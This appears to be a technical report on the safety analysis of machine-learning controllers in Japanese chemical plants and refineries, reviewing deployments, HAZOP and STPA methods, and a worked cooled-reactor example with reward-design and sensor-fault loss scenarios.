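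Safety was considered before the loop was closed. Yokogawa says JSR's tasks included evaluating the AI control system's safety and validity and considering what safety systems a real plant would need. This work may have been at least as thorough as anything in the guideline, but the companies listed only the tasks and did not publish the findings.

JSR and Yokogawa must have known about the guideline. Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the trial for Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, JSR's head of production engineering, had worked together on the committee that drafted it. The committee was still meeting when the project started in August 2020. If these two companies changed modes without publishing a new record, companies that know the guideline less well seem unlikely to publish one.

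### Commissioning in stages

The engineers modelled the column in OmegaLand, a plant simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary, and the algorithm learned on that model by trial and error. In 2022 Yokogawa wrote that the model came from the plant's design information, while Control Global reported in 2026 that the team used actual plant data. Both accounts may be right, since engineers can build a simulator from design documents and then adjust it to match measurements. The source matters because a simulator built only from design documents represents a column with clean tubes and valves that move exactly as specified.

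Matsubara says that designing the reward function is the key to reinforcement learning and requires knowledge of process control. The companies' accounts omit the function. With it, an analyst could see how much waste heat the controller was trained to give up to avoid a low level, which is close to the central safety question for this column.

Engineers then examined the controller's behaviour on past data, checking whether it was stable and what it did at times when the plant had had problems. If they found its behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training the controller. Under this rule, an unexplained action counts as a fault even if the result is good. That is a little hard to reconcile with the staff's later remark that the controller sometimes makes valve movements "that humans would never think of". Perhaps the engineers could explain those movements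 afterwards, but the companies give no example.

For about the next six months, the controller proposed valve settings, and the operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Yokogawa lists several checks on live data, including whether the controller was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions.

An engineer might reasonably trust this stage most, because the real column was responding to the controller's choices while experienced people screened them.

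The filter also limited what they could learn, because a proposal that an operator rejected never reached the valve. Nobody found out what the column would have done, or how the controller would have dealt with the consequences of its own bad move. The companies have not said how many proposals the operators rejected, or why. A list of those rejections would be very useful to an STPA analyst, since many would be candidate unsafe control actions.

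The two teams did this work through weekly online meetings during the pandemic and first met in person at the final debriefing. Plant staff told Yokogawa that meeting in person from the start would have made it easier to share information.

The engineers connected the controller to CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's distributed control system, for closed-loop operation. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrained the controller, according to Control Global, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop the controller and return to conventional operation. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

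These are the right kinds of safeguard, but the companies only list them. In a footnote to the 2022 announcement, Yokogawa defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents start-up unless certain conditions hold, which would not protect a column that is already running. The announcement also mentions emergency shutdown devices, and the plant's staff mention safety instrumentation, so the column presumably has trips as well. A HAZOP would also show which reading trips which valve, and whether the trips have their own level gauge or share the controller's.

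The casebook describes two more systems that the companies built during the project. One used AI to show the state of the process, and the other measured the controller's performance. The companies planned eventually to have a separate AI assess both in real time. Such a monitor might warn operators when the column leaves the training range. The companies' later accounts don't mention the monitor, so it is unclear whether it ran during the trial.

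### The operators who telephoned

During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask if they could stop the AI, but they evidently left it on, since the run was continuous. He told Yokogawa that the operators were a little nervous at first because the controller could operate the valves in ways they had not thought of, and that they now feel comfortable with it.

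Yokogawa presents this as growing trust, but it is also the best published evidence of how the human safeguard worked in practice. In advisory mode, an operator who doubts a setting can simply not enter it, and the valves stay where they are, whereas doing nothing in closed-loop mode leaves the controller in charge. The safeguard then depends on somebody deciding to step in, and these operators did not seem sure that the decision was theirs. A phone call does no harm if the level is drifting slowly, but in a fast upset it could use up the time in which stopping the controller would have helped.

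In STPA terms, the operator's stop command is a control action, and withholding it or giving it late is unsafe while the controller is driving the column towards a limit. The calls suggest a loss scenario in which the operator sees an unfamiliar pair of valve movements, can't tell whether they are right, and waits for permission to stop the controller. A simple remedy is to write down the readings at which an operator must stop it without asking. The planned responses to malfunctions may have included such a rule, but a controller that moves the valves strangely while working as trained isn't obviously malfunctioning.

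The staff Yokogawa interviewed said they weren't worried about the trial because they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation if something went wrong. On this column, normal operation meant setting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. In 2021 the companies expected the controller to reduce the number of staff on duty around the clock, and operators who no longer make these adjustments will get out of practice. In the casebook, Kansai Electric Power raises a similar concern about its own power stations, where accident response still relies on veterans' know-how and the company fears that skills will decline as routine work is automated. The Yokkaichi column has run automatically for four years, so the return to manual control counts as a safeguard only if operators rehearse it regularly. The companies don't say whether this happens.

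### The record since the trial

According to Sakura, nobody took manual control during the 35 days, and there was no off-spec product. Yokogawa wrote slightly more loosely in 2022 that "basically, no human intervention was required". The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and a new version of the control model went into operation in April 2022. Yokogawa had modified it to make it more stable, based on what the companies had learned from how the earlier version behaved.

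The field test lasted almost a year. On 30 March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant would officially adopt the controller. They reported observing no problems while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and a 40 per cent reduction in steam use compared with manual control. In a footnote, they specify that the reduction is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam that the column uses.

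The companies' accounts of the control model don't quite agree. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. In its later success story, a new version starts up after the shutdown. The engineers may have had the new version ready before the modifications, or Yokogawa may have been referring to the model's general design in the announcement. Continued use after the modifications is evidence of the controller's robustness only if engineers hadn't refitted it first. If they had, it is evidence about their maintenance, and each new version needs its own tests.

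The staff told Yokogawa that the current model kept the level within 5 per cent of its target, and that more versions were coming to get this down to about 2 per cent. If the new model did not work, they would go straight back to the current one. That plan is reasonable if a new model performs badly from the start, but it is less help if the model performs well for months and then meets a condition that nobody tested.

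A steady level reading is limited evidence, because a gauge that misreads a heavy feed, as the one on the illustrative column does, can give an equally steady reading. ENEOS Materials says its controller coped with daily changes in feed composition, which is encouraging but does not show that the column's gauge reads correctly with every feed.

The latest claim dates from 2026, when Sakura said that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. The source is again Control Global's sponsored article about a talk at Yokogawa's own conference. Yokogawa has sold the technology as a service since February 2023, and the ENEOS Materials team won a company award for the project, so both companies have an interest in reporting success. Still, a plant would be unlikely to keep a troublesome controller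 on a butadiene column for four years, so its continued use is some evidence for Sakura's claim.

"Model-related", however, leaves out failed sensors, sticking valves and a lost connection between the controller and the DCS, all of which a CHAZOP would cover and a learned controller might handle badly. The companies have also not said how often the rule-based limits cut off an output, operators switched the controller off or the interlocks acted. If the limits cut off outputs every day, the four-year record largely reflects the limits rather than the controller. The controller has probably made the column safer if the interlocks acted less often than they had under manual control, which ENEOS Materials should be able to show from its alarm and trip logs.

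## ENEOS with Preferred Networks, and other chemical deployments

The other 2021 record on operational optimization comes from the refiner ENEOS and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. They assessed a closed-loop system from the start, whereas Yokogawa and JSR had assessed an advisory system at Yokkaichi. The closed-loop system sends its output directly to the plant, and operators only monitor the result. ENEOS has since used it on two units at its Kawasaki refinery. One of them also makes butadiene, but it is separate from the Yokkaichi column.

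According to the summary by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, the system should keep the plant steady when the weather disturbs it and run it at least as efficiently as experienced operators do. In a project sheet published by the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, ENEOS also gave safety as a reason, noting that fires and leaks at Japan's hazardous facilities were not declining and that qualified operators were becoming harder to find. The companies expected fewer operating mistakes and wanted freed-up staff to look for equipment faults.

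### From a prediction to a valve position

The companies used supervised regression, which fits a model to past examples with known outcomes. Each example pairs flows, temperatures, pressures, levels and fluid properties from a period of plant history with the later value of a product property or flow.

A prediction doesn't move a valve, so the system also needs a way to choose. The companies have not published theirs, but the usual scheme is:

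*ŷ* = *f*(*x*, *u*)

*u*\* = the *u* within the permitted range that gives the highest *J*(*ŷ*)

Here *x* is the recent readings, *u* is a candidate set of valve positions, *ŷ* is the predicted outcome and *J* is a score. The companies' score converts production and energy efficiency into money. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) includes a chart that fits this scheme, in which the system predicted that a product property would pass its upper limit if nobody acted, then adjusted the plant to keep it within range. But Preferred Networks writes that the system also predicts the valve operations required, so it may partly imitate what operators did in similar situations.

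Engineers can check each prediction against what the plant then does, which they may not be able to do with a controller trained only on a reward. But the scheme has two weaknesses that a hazard analysis should cover.

A model trained only on a plant's operating history could learn the wrong effect of a control action because of the operators' habits. If they always opened a draw-off valve when the level was rising, high levels would tend to follow an open valve, and the model could learn that opening the valve raises the level. ENEOS (2021) says the training data included simulator data as well as past operating data. On a simulator, engineers can open the valve when no operator would have, which should correct the mistake if the simulator is accurate.

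The other weakness is the search, which selects the setting with the highest predicted score. Suppose the system compares 1,000 candidate settings and predicts 995 of them well, but rates five far too highly. Its average error is small, yet it will probably choose one of those five. Good average accuracy on test data is therefore weak evidence that the few predictions the system acts on are accurate. These overestimates are most likely where the training data are thin.

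### Announcing unknown territory

ENEOS and Preferred Networks set two goals for risk avoidance. One is that the system should not take the equipment beyond its design limits, so the system's outputs must stay within the allowable range for safe operation. JSR and Yokogawa set nearly the same goal.

Their second goal is for the system to indicate whether the plant is within the training range and to announce "this is an unknown field" when it is not. The companies also require the system to keep its rate of mistaking unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones to "a certain level".

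This error needs its own limit because overall accuracy hides it. If conditions are outside the training range in 100 of 10,000 checks, a detector that always reports familiar conditions is right 99 per cent of the time but never gives a warning. It is also worse than having no detector, since operators may take the lack of warnings as assurance and watch the plant less closely.

Now suppose the companies allow the detector to miss at most five of the 100. Engineers can achieve this by making it more sensitive, but it will then flag some familiar conditions too. If it flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 checks, it produces 198 false announcements and 95 true ones. With two in three announcements false, operators will soon stop reacting to them. The companies therefore also need a limit on false announcements, which the summary doesn't include.

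Measuring the error rate is also difficult, because engineers need conditions known to be outside the range. They could leave one type of crude oil out of the training data and check whether the detector flags it as new, but they would learn little about whether it would flag a fouled heat exchanger. They also have to define "outside". The simplest test compares each reading with its highest and lowest values in training. It misses new combinations of ordinary values, such as a feed rate and a steam flow that never occurred together. A test based on the distance to the nearest training example can catch these, but engineers then have to choose a threshold. The companies have not published their definition.

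A detector can't pick up a change that its sensors don't register. In the illustrative distillation column, the gauge still shows a familiar level when the feed is heavy, so the system would detect the new feed only if another reading changed, such as the temperature at the base.

The summary also omits what happens after the announcement. If the system keeps sending commands, it is controlling the plant in conditions where its predictions are least reliable. If it freezes the valves, their positions may be wrong for a feed that is still changing. If it hands over to the operators, they take over the plant in an unfamiliar state, perhaps after months of only watching it. An STPA analyst would treat the handover as a control action and examine what happens if it comes too late.

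### The HAZOP behind the valve limits

The summary gives no AISL for this system, and its box for the external safety mechanism contains only the template's stock examples. Maruyama (2024), in *On Best Practice of Quality Management for ML-Based Systems*, provides some of the missing detail. He reviews three machine-learning systems in commercial use, one of which he describes as the world's first automatic operation of an oil-refining plant. He does not name the companies, but this is probably ENEOS's system, since the description fits and Preferred Networks is one of his affiliations.

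Maruyama, drawing on a 2021 conference paper by Hirai and colleagues, says the team applied the guideline to the learned component in addition to a HAZOP. An existing rule-based system filters out the component's unwanted outputs, and the valve openings must stay within ranges taken from the HAZOP. His account therefore gives the source of the limits, which is still unclear for Yokkaichi. But he includes no HAZOP table, so readers can't see which deviations the team considered or why a particular valve may open no further than 60 per cent.

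Maruyama goes too far in writing that these guardrails remove the hazards that the learned component causes, because separate ranges still allow bad combinations of valve positions and permitted movements at the wrong moment. If each of 13 valves can be low, in the middle or high within its range, there are about 1.6 million combinations. A HAZOP team can't go through them all, but it could go through the 78 pairs of valves and write a rule for each pair that conflicts. Maruyama accepts that no formal method lists every hazard, and that for now the search depends on the imagination of the people involved.

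He also writes that a control error could shut down the plant or cause an accident. If that accident could injure someone, ENEOS would generally have needed either a SIL assessment under the Liaison Council's guideline or interlocks that rule out the injury. It may well have had one of these, but it hasn't published evidence of either.

### Kawasaki since the assessment

The record dates from March 2021. ENEOS and Preferred Networks announced a trial that December and have since reported continuous operation of two units:

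| Operation | Unit | Sensors | Key factors monitored | Valves adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day trial, announced December 2021 | Butadiene extraction | Not given | 25 | 12 |
| Continuous from January 2023 | Butadiene extraction | 363 | 13 | 9 |
| Continuous from January 2024 | Atmospheric distillation of crude oil | 930 | 24 | 13 |

In continuous operation, the system on the butadiene unit covered three fewer valves and just over half as many key factors as in the trial. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) mentions repeated tests between the two stages but doesn't explain the change. A smaller system is easier to analyse. However, if operators or conventional loops took over the three valves, they and the learned system can disturb each other's control of the unit, and the HAZOP would need to cover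 those interactions too.

The crude unit, which carries out a refinery's first big separation by atmospheric distillation, is a harder test because the mixture entering it changes whenever the refinery switches to another crude. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) says that the system keeps the unit stable during these switches, and shows a chart of one. The system's announcement that it is in unknown territory should matter most here, since a refinery may buy a crude it has never processed before. The companies have not reported how often the system has made that announcement, or whether it was right.

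ENEOS and Preferred Networks report that both units ran more economically, efficiently and stably than under manual operation, but they give no figures. In 2021 they set a goal of bringing the number of DCS alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. The plant's computers record every alarm, so the companies could easily publish a count from before and after deployment, but they haven't. Their announcements also don't describe a safety review or mention the guideline.

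ENEOS (2023) notes that tighter control lets the plant run closer to its constraint values, a remark that does not appear in Preferred Networks' English announcement. Running closer to a limit also leaves less margin for measurement error. Suppose a product may contain at most 100 parts per million of an impurity. If the level swings by 20 either way, operators have to aim for 80. If the learned system cuts the swings to 5, they can aim for 95 and save energy. But if the analyser reads 10 too low, the true level is then at or above 100 all the time, whereas with the old target it would have passed 100 only near the peaks.

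Exceeding an impurity limit spoils product. Moving a temperature or pressure target closer to its trip limit can raise the demand rate on the safety instrumented system. Steadier control lowers the demand rate if the target stays where it was. Whether Kawasaki is safer than before therefore depends partly on how much of the new margin ENEOS has used to move targets closer to their limits, and for which constraints.

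ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation. The companies have said since 2021 that they would extend the system to other refineries, and since 2023 that they would sell it to outside customers. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026) still names only the Kawasaki refinery for automatic operation. The article also mentions a plan to use AI in maintenance at nine refineries by the 2026 fiscal year.

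### Learned control as a product

Beyond Yokkaichi, Yokogawa has worked with Aramco, the Saudi oil company, at the Fadhili gas plant. When it launched its commercial control service, Yokogawa also offered consulting that ranges from identifying control problems to calculating cost-effectiveness and "includes safety". It did not name a hazard analysis method or publish an example of the result. A buyer can't tell whether the consultants conduct a HAZOP of the customer's plant, review an existing one, or only help set limits on the outputs.

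The engineering company Chiyoda has given more detail about a system that advises refinery operators when they switch from one crude oil to another. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency and its partner ministries report in a draft casebook of November 2020 that the system shortens the switch and increases the yield of kerosene and diesel. Chiyoda's engineers trained it partly on simulated data, because even a plant with a long history has run at only a few combinations of settings.

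Chiyoda told its customer that operators who relied too much on the system would lose time but would not create a safety problem. It reasoned that the system can't propose settings outside the equipment's normal operating bounds and has no effect on the refinery's safety functions. These are sensible design rules, but they don't establish Chiyoda's conclusion, because a poor proposal within those bounds could still bring the unit closer to a trip, and safety would then depend on the trip working. The ministries were more cautious in the same casebook, warning that before AI replaces human judgement, companies must thoroughly analyse the injuries and losses that its errors could cause.

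*Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services*, from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, assesses the risks of a very similar adviser as a typical case. The adviser is trained by deep reinforcement learning on a simulator and proposes settings for when the plant switches crude oils. Chiyoda helped, but did not assess the case itself. The researchers list 12 risk scenarios, including a feed whose composition differs from the training data, sensor noise, operators who come to depend on the system and can't correct its errors, and abnormal output from which the plant can't return to normal. They then assign countermeasures to the developer, the service provider and the operators.

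This list is useful, and much of it would also apply to a closed-loop system. It doesn't replace a HAZOP, because the researchers don't trace any scenario to a particular vessel, temperature or injury. In their description of the system, they put "No" for safety risk, although one of their scenarios is abnormal output that interferes with the plant. They also put "No" for showing operators the evidence for a proposal, although showing it is the first countermeasure they recommend against overreliance.

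When an unfamiliar feed arrives, the developers examine how the data have shifted, train a new model, compare it with the old one and agree the change with the operators. This probably takes days at least, and the new crude is already in the column. The researchers also do not specify what the operators should do with the old model's proposals in the meantime.

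## STPA and HAZOP for reinforcement learning on simulated chemical processes

No study has turned up that applies HAZOP, CHAZOP or STPA to a learned controller on a simulated reactor, a simulated column or the Tennessee Eastman process. Control engineers have used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical works with a reactor, a separator and a stripper, as a test problem since 1993, and researchers now try learned controllers on it. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) describes one, tested on a version of the plant with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables. University groups that work on simulated plants could publish the full hazard tables that ENEOS and Yokogawa have not.

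Finding no such study is weak evidence that none exists. We ran only four searches, three of a preprint archive and one of the web, and none included the word CHAZOP. A process-safety journal could easily have published a study that these searches missed.

A literature survey gives somewhat better evidence up to 2023. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) started with 144 papers and kept the 31 that combined STPA with machine learning or autonomous systems. Eleven of the 31 concern self-driving vehicles. The others include ships, drones, robots, a crane and a smart television, but no chemical plant. However, the search terms included "machine learning" but not "reinforcement learning", and the search did not cover HAZOP studies. Published STPA or HAZOP studies of reinforcement learning on simulated chemical processes are therefore few, and there may be none.

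### A conventional reactor for comparison

Analysts have applied STPA to chemical processes with conventional controllers, and their work shows what a study of a learned controller might look like. In *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, Rodríguez and Díaz knew of no earlier publication on how to use STPA in that industry, and they found that they had to change the method. Analysts using STPA check whether a controller gives or withholds a command. This suits a switch, but a control valve can be set anywhere between open and shut, so Rodríguez and Díaz added "more" and "less" to the list of ways a command can be wrong. A learned controller usually outputs a number too, so an analysis of one needs the same addition.

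Rodríguez and Díaz's simplest case is a batch reactor that makes a polymer. It takes in a monomer and an initiator, which starts the reaction, and one control loop adjusts the cooling water to hold the temperature. Each of the three flows can be correct, too high, too low or absent, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. They mark as hazardous the 18 in which both ingredients are flowing and the cooling water is too low or absent.

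A HAZOP team that applies "no" to the cooling flow learns that the temperature may rise. The table's safe rows also show that losing the cooling does no harm if either the monomer or the initiator has stopped flowing, so the remedy is to shut off the feeds. But the rows cover only flows and omit the vessel's contents, so stopping the feeds makes the reactor safe only after it has used up the monomer or initiator already inside.

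The tables grow quickly. A second reactor with five controllers needs 3⁵ = 243 rows for that vessel alone. Rodríguez and Díaz also leave out operators, alarms and maintenance, which they planned to cover in a later paper.

They then compared STPA with a published HAZOP of an oil vaporiser. STPA led to the same low-flow alarm and gave more detail about which combinations were dangerous. However, the HAZOP guide word "other than" prompts a team to consider water arriving instead of oil, and nothing in the STPA table did. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP's assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. The vaporiser comparison suggests that STPA can also miss causes that HAZOP finds. This omission matters for learned controllers because an unexpected material is one of the most likely causes of a plant leaving the controller's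 training range.

Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez (2025), in *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, provide a baseline by analysing a conventional control loop at a working steelworks in Algeria. The loop holds the level of molten steel in a mould by changing the speed at which rollers withdraw the solidifying strand. The analysts list five hazards, from overflow to an interruption of casting, and include the operator in the control structure. They warn that a slight lag in the drive and a slight drift in the gauge, each harmless alone, can together produce an unsafe command; a learned controller would have the same problem.

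### Extending the analysis to training

Qi and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed analysed a system only in operation, and just two also modelled its development. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the control structure. It treats the reward function, the simulated training scenarios and the training settings as control actions, so an analyst can ask STPA's questions about a reward function just as they would about a valve. DeepSTPA also gives each layer of the neural network its own box in the diagram.

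The published demonstration uses a car's automatic emergency brake, not a process plant. The brake is controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The analysis lists five unsafe control actions. Two are actions by the developers, who may write an incomplete reward function or choose the wrong training settings. One is the ordinary finding that the brake does not give the correct signal. The other two arise inside the network, where, for example, the highest estimated reward may differ from the true one.

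The entries for developers are the part worth applying to a chemical plant, because they include the reward function in the analysis. The entries for layers are less convincing. A badly sized filter in a network is a cause of a wrong command rather than a command itself, so ordinary STPA would list it as a loss scenario. The remedies are mostly standard training advice, such as balancing new actions against ones that have worked before, and none of the four proposed for the wrong estimate limits what the brake may do. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, but the rating is their own and purely qualitative, and they concede that the new method takes more time.

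Some of the same researchers had already adapted HAZOP to machine learning in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022). A node can be "data collection" or "labelling" instead of a length of pipe. The guide word "less", which a plant team might read as too little water, means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The paper demonstrates the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock, covering the vehicle's perception but not the reinforcement learning that plans its movements. In the analysis, a loss of camera data leads to an erratic path at the whole-vehicle level, and mislabelled images lead to poor accuracy at the development level.

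The researchers call older methods such as CHAZOP obsolete for such systems. This goes too far, because the plant still has cards and cables that can fail. The researchers' guide words would still be useful in a real plant. For instance, applying "less" to the simulator's operating records should prompt a team to ask how many of them came from a fouled heat exchanger.

The example nearest to a thermal process is a toy water heater. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, study systems that change their own settings while running. An ordinary control loop runs the heater, and a supervising program selects the loop's constants from a fixed list to suit the conditions. For one hazard, excessive temperature, they found eight unsafe control actions, 12 loss scenarios and 15 mitigations. In one case the supervisor receives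 data about a change in inflow too late and selects constants for the old conditions. The analysis was done on paper for a device much simpler than any column, and the supervisor isn't a trained network, but the counts suggest how long the list for a real reactor would be.

Diemert and Weber also grade adaptations by what designers can establish about their safety beforehand. The lowest grade covers adaptations that do not touch safety functions. The next covers choices from a list of settings that are safe in all conditions, and the one after that covers choices from settings that are safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check first. The top grade covers settings that nobody could show to be safe in advance. A plant that retrains its controller offline and tests each version can try to stay out of the top grade, but a plant whose controller keeps learning during operation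 probably can't avoid it.

### Running the policy to find its hazards

An analyst can't read a trained policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action, but can run it as often as the computer allows. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses such runs to look for hazards. It defines losses and hazards in the usual way, then divides the task, rather than the controller, into subtasks. Analysts run the trained policy on each subtask while disturbing its sensors, actuators or surroundings, and look for actions that lead to a hazard. Developers then change the reward or the training conditions to address the problems found, and the analysis starts again.

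The demonstration uses a simulated delivery drone in a forest, so it does not concern a process plant either. The researchers trained the drone for 20 million steps and divided its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, with one unsafe control action for each of STPA's four queries. In still air and in a light breeze, the drone got past a single tree every time. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent.

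The first hazard on the list was the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. In still air, the easiest test, the drone completed all 20 runs but sometimes came too close. The 100 per cent success rate did not reflect these close approaches, which is a good argument for analysing hazards before deciding what to measure.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy around obstacles like those in training and in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems generous, because a 95 per cent success rate means that one flight in 20 failed. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent. The researchers then added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results to a later paper. Using the analysis to guide further training is the method's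 most attractive feature, but they haven't yet shown that it works.

The method should suit a batch reactor, which has natural phases such as charging, heating, reaction and cooling. A continuous plant may spend months in one phase, so an analyst would have to divide its operation by condition, such as start-up, a change of feed or a partial loss of cooling. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* includes a step that fits a set of hidden states to an expert's operating records, and those states might provide a first division. Senczyszyn and colleagues rely mainly on experts to make the division and list that as a limitation. They also warn that testing can miss rare cases and that a simulator may not include every way the system can fail.

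Despite its nearly identical name, *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) analyses an ordinary control system and uses reinforcement learning only to search for loss scenarios. People carry out the first three steps of STPA and build the results into a simulation. An agent then operates the simulated system and earns a reward for each safe command. Whenever it gives an unsafe command, the researchers save the path that led there as a possible loss scenario.

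Their system is the set of doors between a railway platform and the track, again not a process plant. The door has four positions, the train can be stopped, ready or moving, an obstacle is present or absent, and the controller can open or close the door. There are therefore 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, half of them hazardous. The researchers obtained 38 loss scenarios from 1,000 simulated episodes. The most frequent hazard, at 38 per cent of the total, was a door left open as the train prepared to depart.

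An analyst could go through 48 combinations in an afternoon, so this case does not show that an agent finds hazards people miss. The agent's choices were also partly random by design, and the frequencies measure how often it reached each hazard, not how often a real door controller would. The method is more promising for a reactor, because nobody can list all of a reactor's states. An agent could search for the combination of feed changes, fouling and sensor errors that drives a learned controller to its limit, although it would find only combinations the simulator can represent.

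HAZOP could use a simulator in a similar way. *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study* (Danko, Janošovský and colleagues, 2018) combines HAZOP with a mathematical model of the process and treats the control system as the first layer of protection. If someone put a learned controller into such a model, a program could work through deviations such as "no flow" and "more temperature" and record how the controller responded to each. Of the missing studies, this one looks like the least work.

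### A cooled tank reactor

This worked example is the author's illustration, and nobody has trained a controller for it. The reactor is a standard textbook model that researchers also use to benchmark reinforcement learning. It is a stirred tank in which a dissolved reactant turns into product and gives off heat, with a jacket of coolant around it. With the concentration *C* in moles per litre, the temperature *T* in kelvin and time in minutes, the model is:

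d*C*/d*t* = (1 − *C*) − *kC*

d*T*/d*t* = (350 − *T*) + 209*kC* − 2.09(*T* − *T*c)

*k* = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × e^(−8750/*T*)

The first bracket in each of the first two equations gives the effect of fresh feed. The terms with *k* represent the reaction, which speeds up steeply as the tank warms. The last term is the heat exchanged with the jacket. The controller chooses the coolant temperature *T*c. On a plant, it would lower this temperature by increasing the coolant flow. This example adds two limits to the model. The coolant can't be colder than 290 K, and an interlock stops the feed at 370 K.

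At 350 K, *k* is almost exactly 1 and the tank converts half of the reactant. The reaction then heats the tank at about 105 K per minute, and coolant at 300 K removes heat at the same rate. But this balance is unstable, so the controller has to keep correcting it. If the tank becomes 1 K warmer and the concentration adjusts, the reaction heats it 3.7 K per minute faster, while the feed and jacket cool it only 3.1 K per minute faster.

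STPA's queries, with "more" and "less" added, give these unsafe control actions:

| Command | When it is unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow not increased | The tank is above 350 K and warming | Heating outgrows cooling |
| Coolant flow reduced | The tank is at or above 350 K, whatever the thermometer shows | The controller itself starts the runaway |
| Coolant flow increased too late | The tank has reached 356 K with half the reactant left | The coldest coolant cannot stop the rise |
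| High coolant flow kept up too long | The tank has cooled well below 350 K | The reaction nearly stops and unreacted feed accumulates |

The margin for a late command is small. At 356 K, with *C* still at 0.5, the reaction heats the tank by 159 K per minute, while the feed and the coldest coolant together cool it by 144 K per minute. The temperature then rises increasingly fast and passes 370 K in less than half a minute.

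The last row concerns extra cooling, which Rodríguez and Díaz treat as always safe. That is correct if the only hazard is a high temperature at that moment. But with coolant at 300 K, this tank can also settle at about 325 K, where the reactant concentration rises to 0.88. If the stored reactant then ignited and the cooling failed, it could heat the tank to about 508 K, compared with 455 K from normal operation.

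In one loss scenario, the developers set the reward's penalty for overheating too low. Suppose they award one point for each percentage point of conversion, averaged over a run, and subtract 1,000 points if the tank passes 370 K. At 352 K the tank converts 53.5 per cent instead of 50, which earns 3.5 more points. If running hotter causes one extra runaway in 400 runs, the extra penalty averages 2.5 points a run. The hotter policy scores better, so training will tend to produce it. In DeepSTPA, setting the penalty too low would be an unsafe control action by the developers.

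An error in the simulator can do similar damage. At 350 K, the tank needs coolant 50 K colder than its contents, and the coldest available is 60 K colder. If deposits on the jacket cut the heat transfer by more than a sixth, even full cooling can't hold the set point. A controller trained in a simulator that leaves out these deposits has no training data for this case and may keep setting the coolant to 300 K.

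Now suppose the jacket is clean but the thermometer suddenly reads 6 K low. When the tank is at 350 K, the screen shows 344 K, so the controller warms the coolant to 305 K. In under 20 seconds the tank reaches 356 K and the screen shows the set point, 350 K. The controller then returns the coolant to 300 K, the setting that kept the tank steady in training. But the reaction now adds 152 K per minute while the feed and jacket remove 123, so the tank keeps heating up. If the interlock uses the same thermometer, it will act at a true 376 K instead of 370 K.

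A hand-written rule that compares the temperature and concentration readings could catch this thermometer fault without any information about the network. At a true 344 K, the concentration would settle near 0.61, but the analyser shows 0.50 before the controller acts.

These figures describe the reactor, and tests would have to show whether a particular controller behaves this way. Tests in the style of RL-STPA could combine six levels of fouling with seven of thermometer error, giving 42 conditions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure in each condition, or 12,600 altogether. A model this small can easily be run that many times. A real jacket takes time to change temperature, so a plant would have less margin than the model.

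### Limits on known variables

A control exercise from the University of Michigan (2021), also about a stirred tank, has students study the explosion at T2 Laboratories and write down the activity and the hazard. Research on safe reinforcement learning tends to start a step later, with a limit that somebody has already chosen. In the usual constrained form, training looks for the policy that gives

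the highest E[Σ *r*] subject to E[Σ *c*] ≤ *d*

where *r* is the reward, *c* is a cost such as 1 for every minute above 370 K, and *d* is the amount of cost the designers will accept on average. Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that such methods "require predefined safety specifications". Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, review ways to combine learning with safe or robust control in chemical plants. A common precaution is to tighten the limit, for example by training against 365 K so that small errors in the model do not carry the real tank past 370.

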